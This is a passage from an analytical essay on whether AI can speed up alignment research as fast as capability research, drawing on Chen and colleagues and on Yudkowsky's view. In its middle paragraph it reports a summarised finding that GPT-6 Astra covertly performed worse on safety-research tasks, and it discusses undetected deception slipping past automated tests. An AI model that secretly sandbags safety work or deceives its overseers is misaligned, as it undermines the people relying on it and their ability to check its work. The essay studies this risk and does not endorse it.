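If 90% of the work of making models more capable can be checked, but only 50% of the work of making them safe, capability research could go up to 10 times as fast and safety research only twice as fast. These fractions are invented, but Chen and colleagues also expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get and some alignment failures appear only after days of work.

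The evidence for Yudkowsky's position is mixed. Agents that find good training methods but judge proposals badly are useful without seeming capable of defeating humanity, so some helpful work comes before the most extreme danger. But a model can deceive the people who rely on it without being superhuman at everything. SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026) summarises an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse on tasks framed as safety research. If models can secretly hold back on the work people want to hand over, a form of $D$ that matters for the handover may come before $H$, and people will need to interpret models well during the handover.

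The pragmatic approach copes best with uneven ability, because it never relied on AI having a general human level of ability across tasks. Developers can give each tool and agent the jobs it has been shown to do well. The risk is that effort will go where results are easiest to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that an automated researcher has no score to improve when a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test for it, and undetected deception is a failure of that kind.
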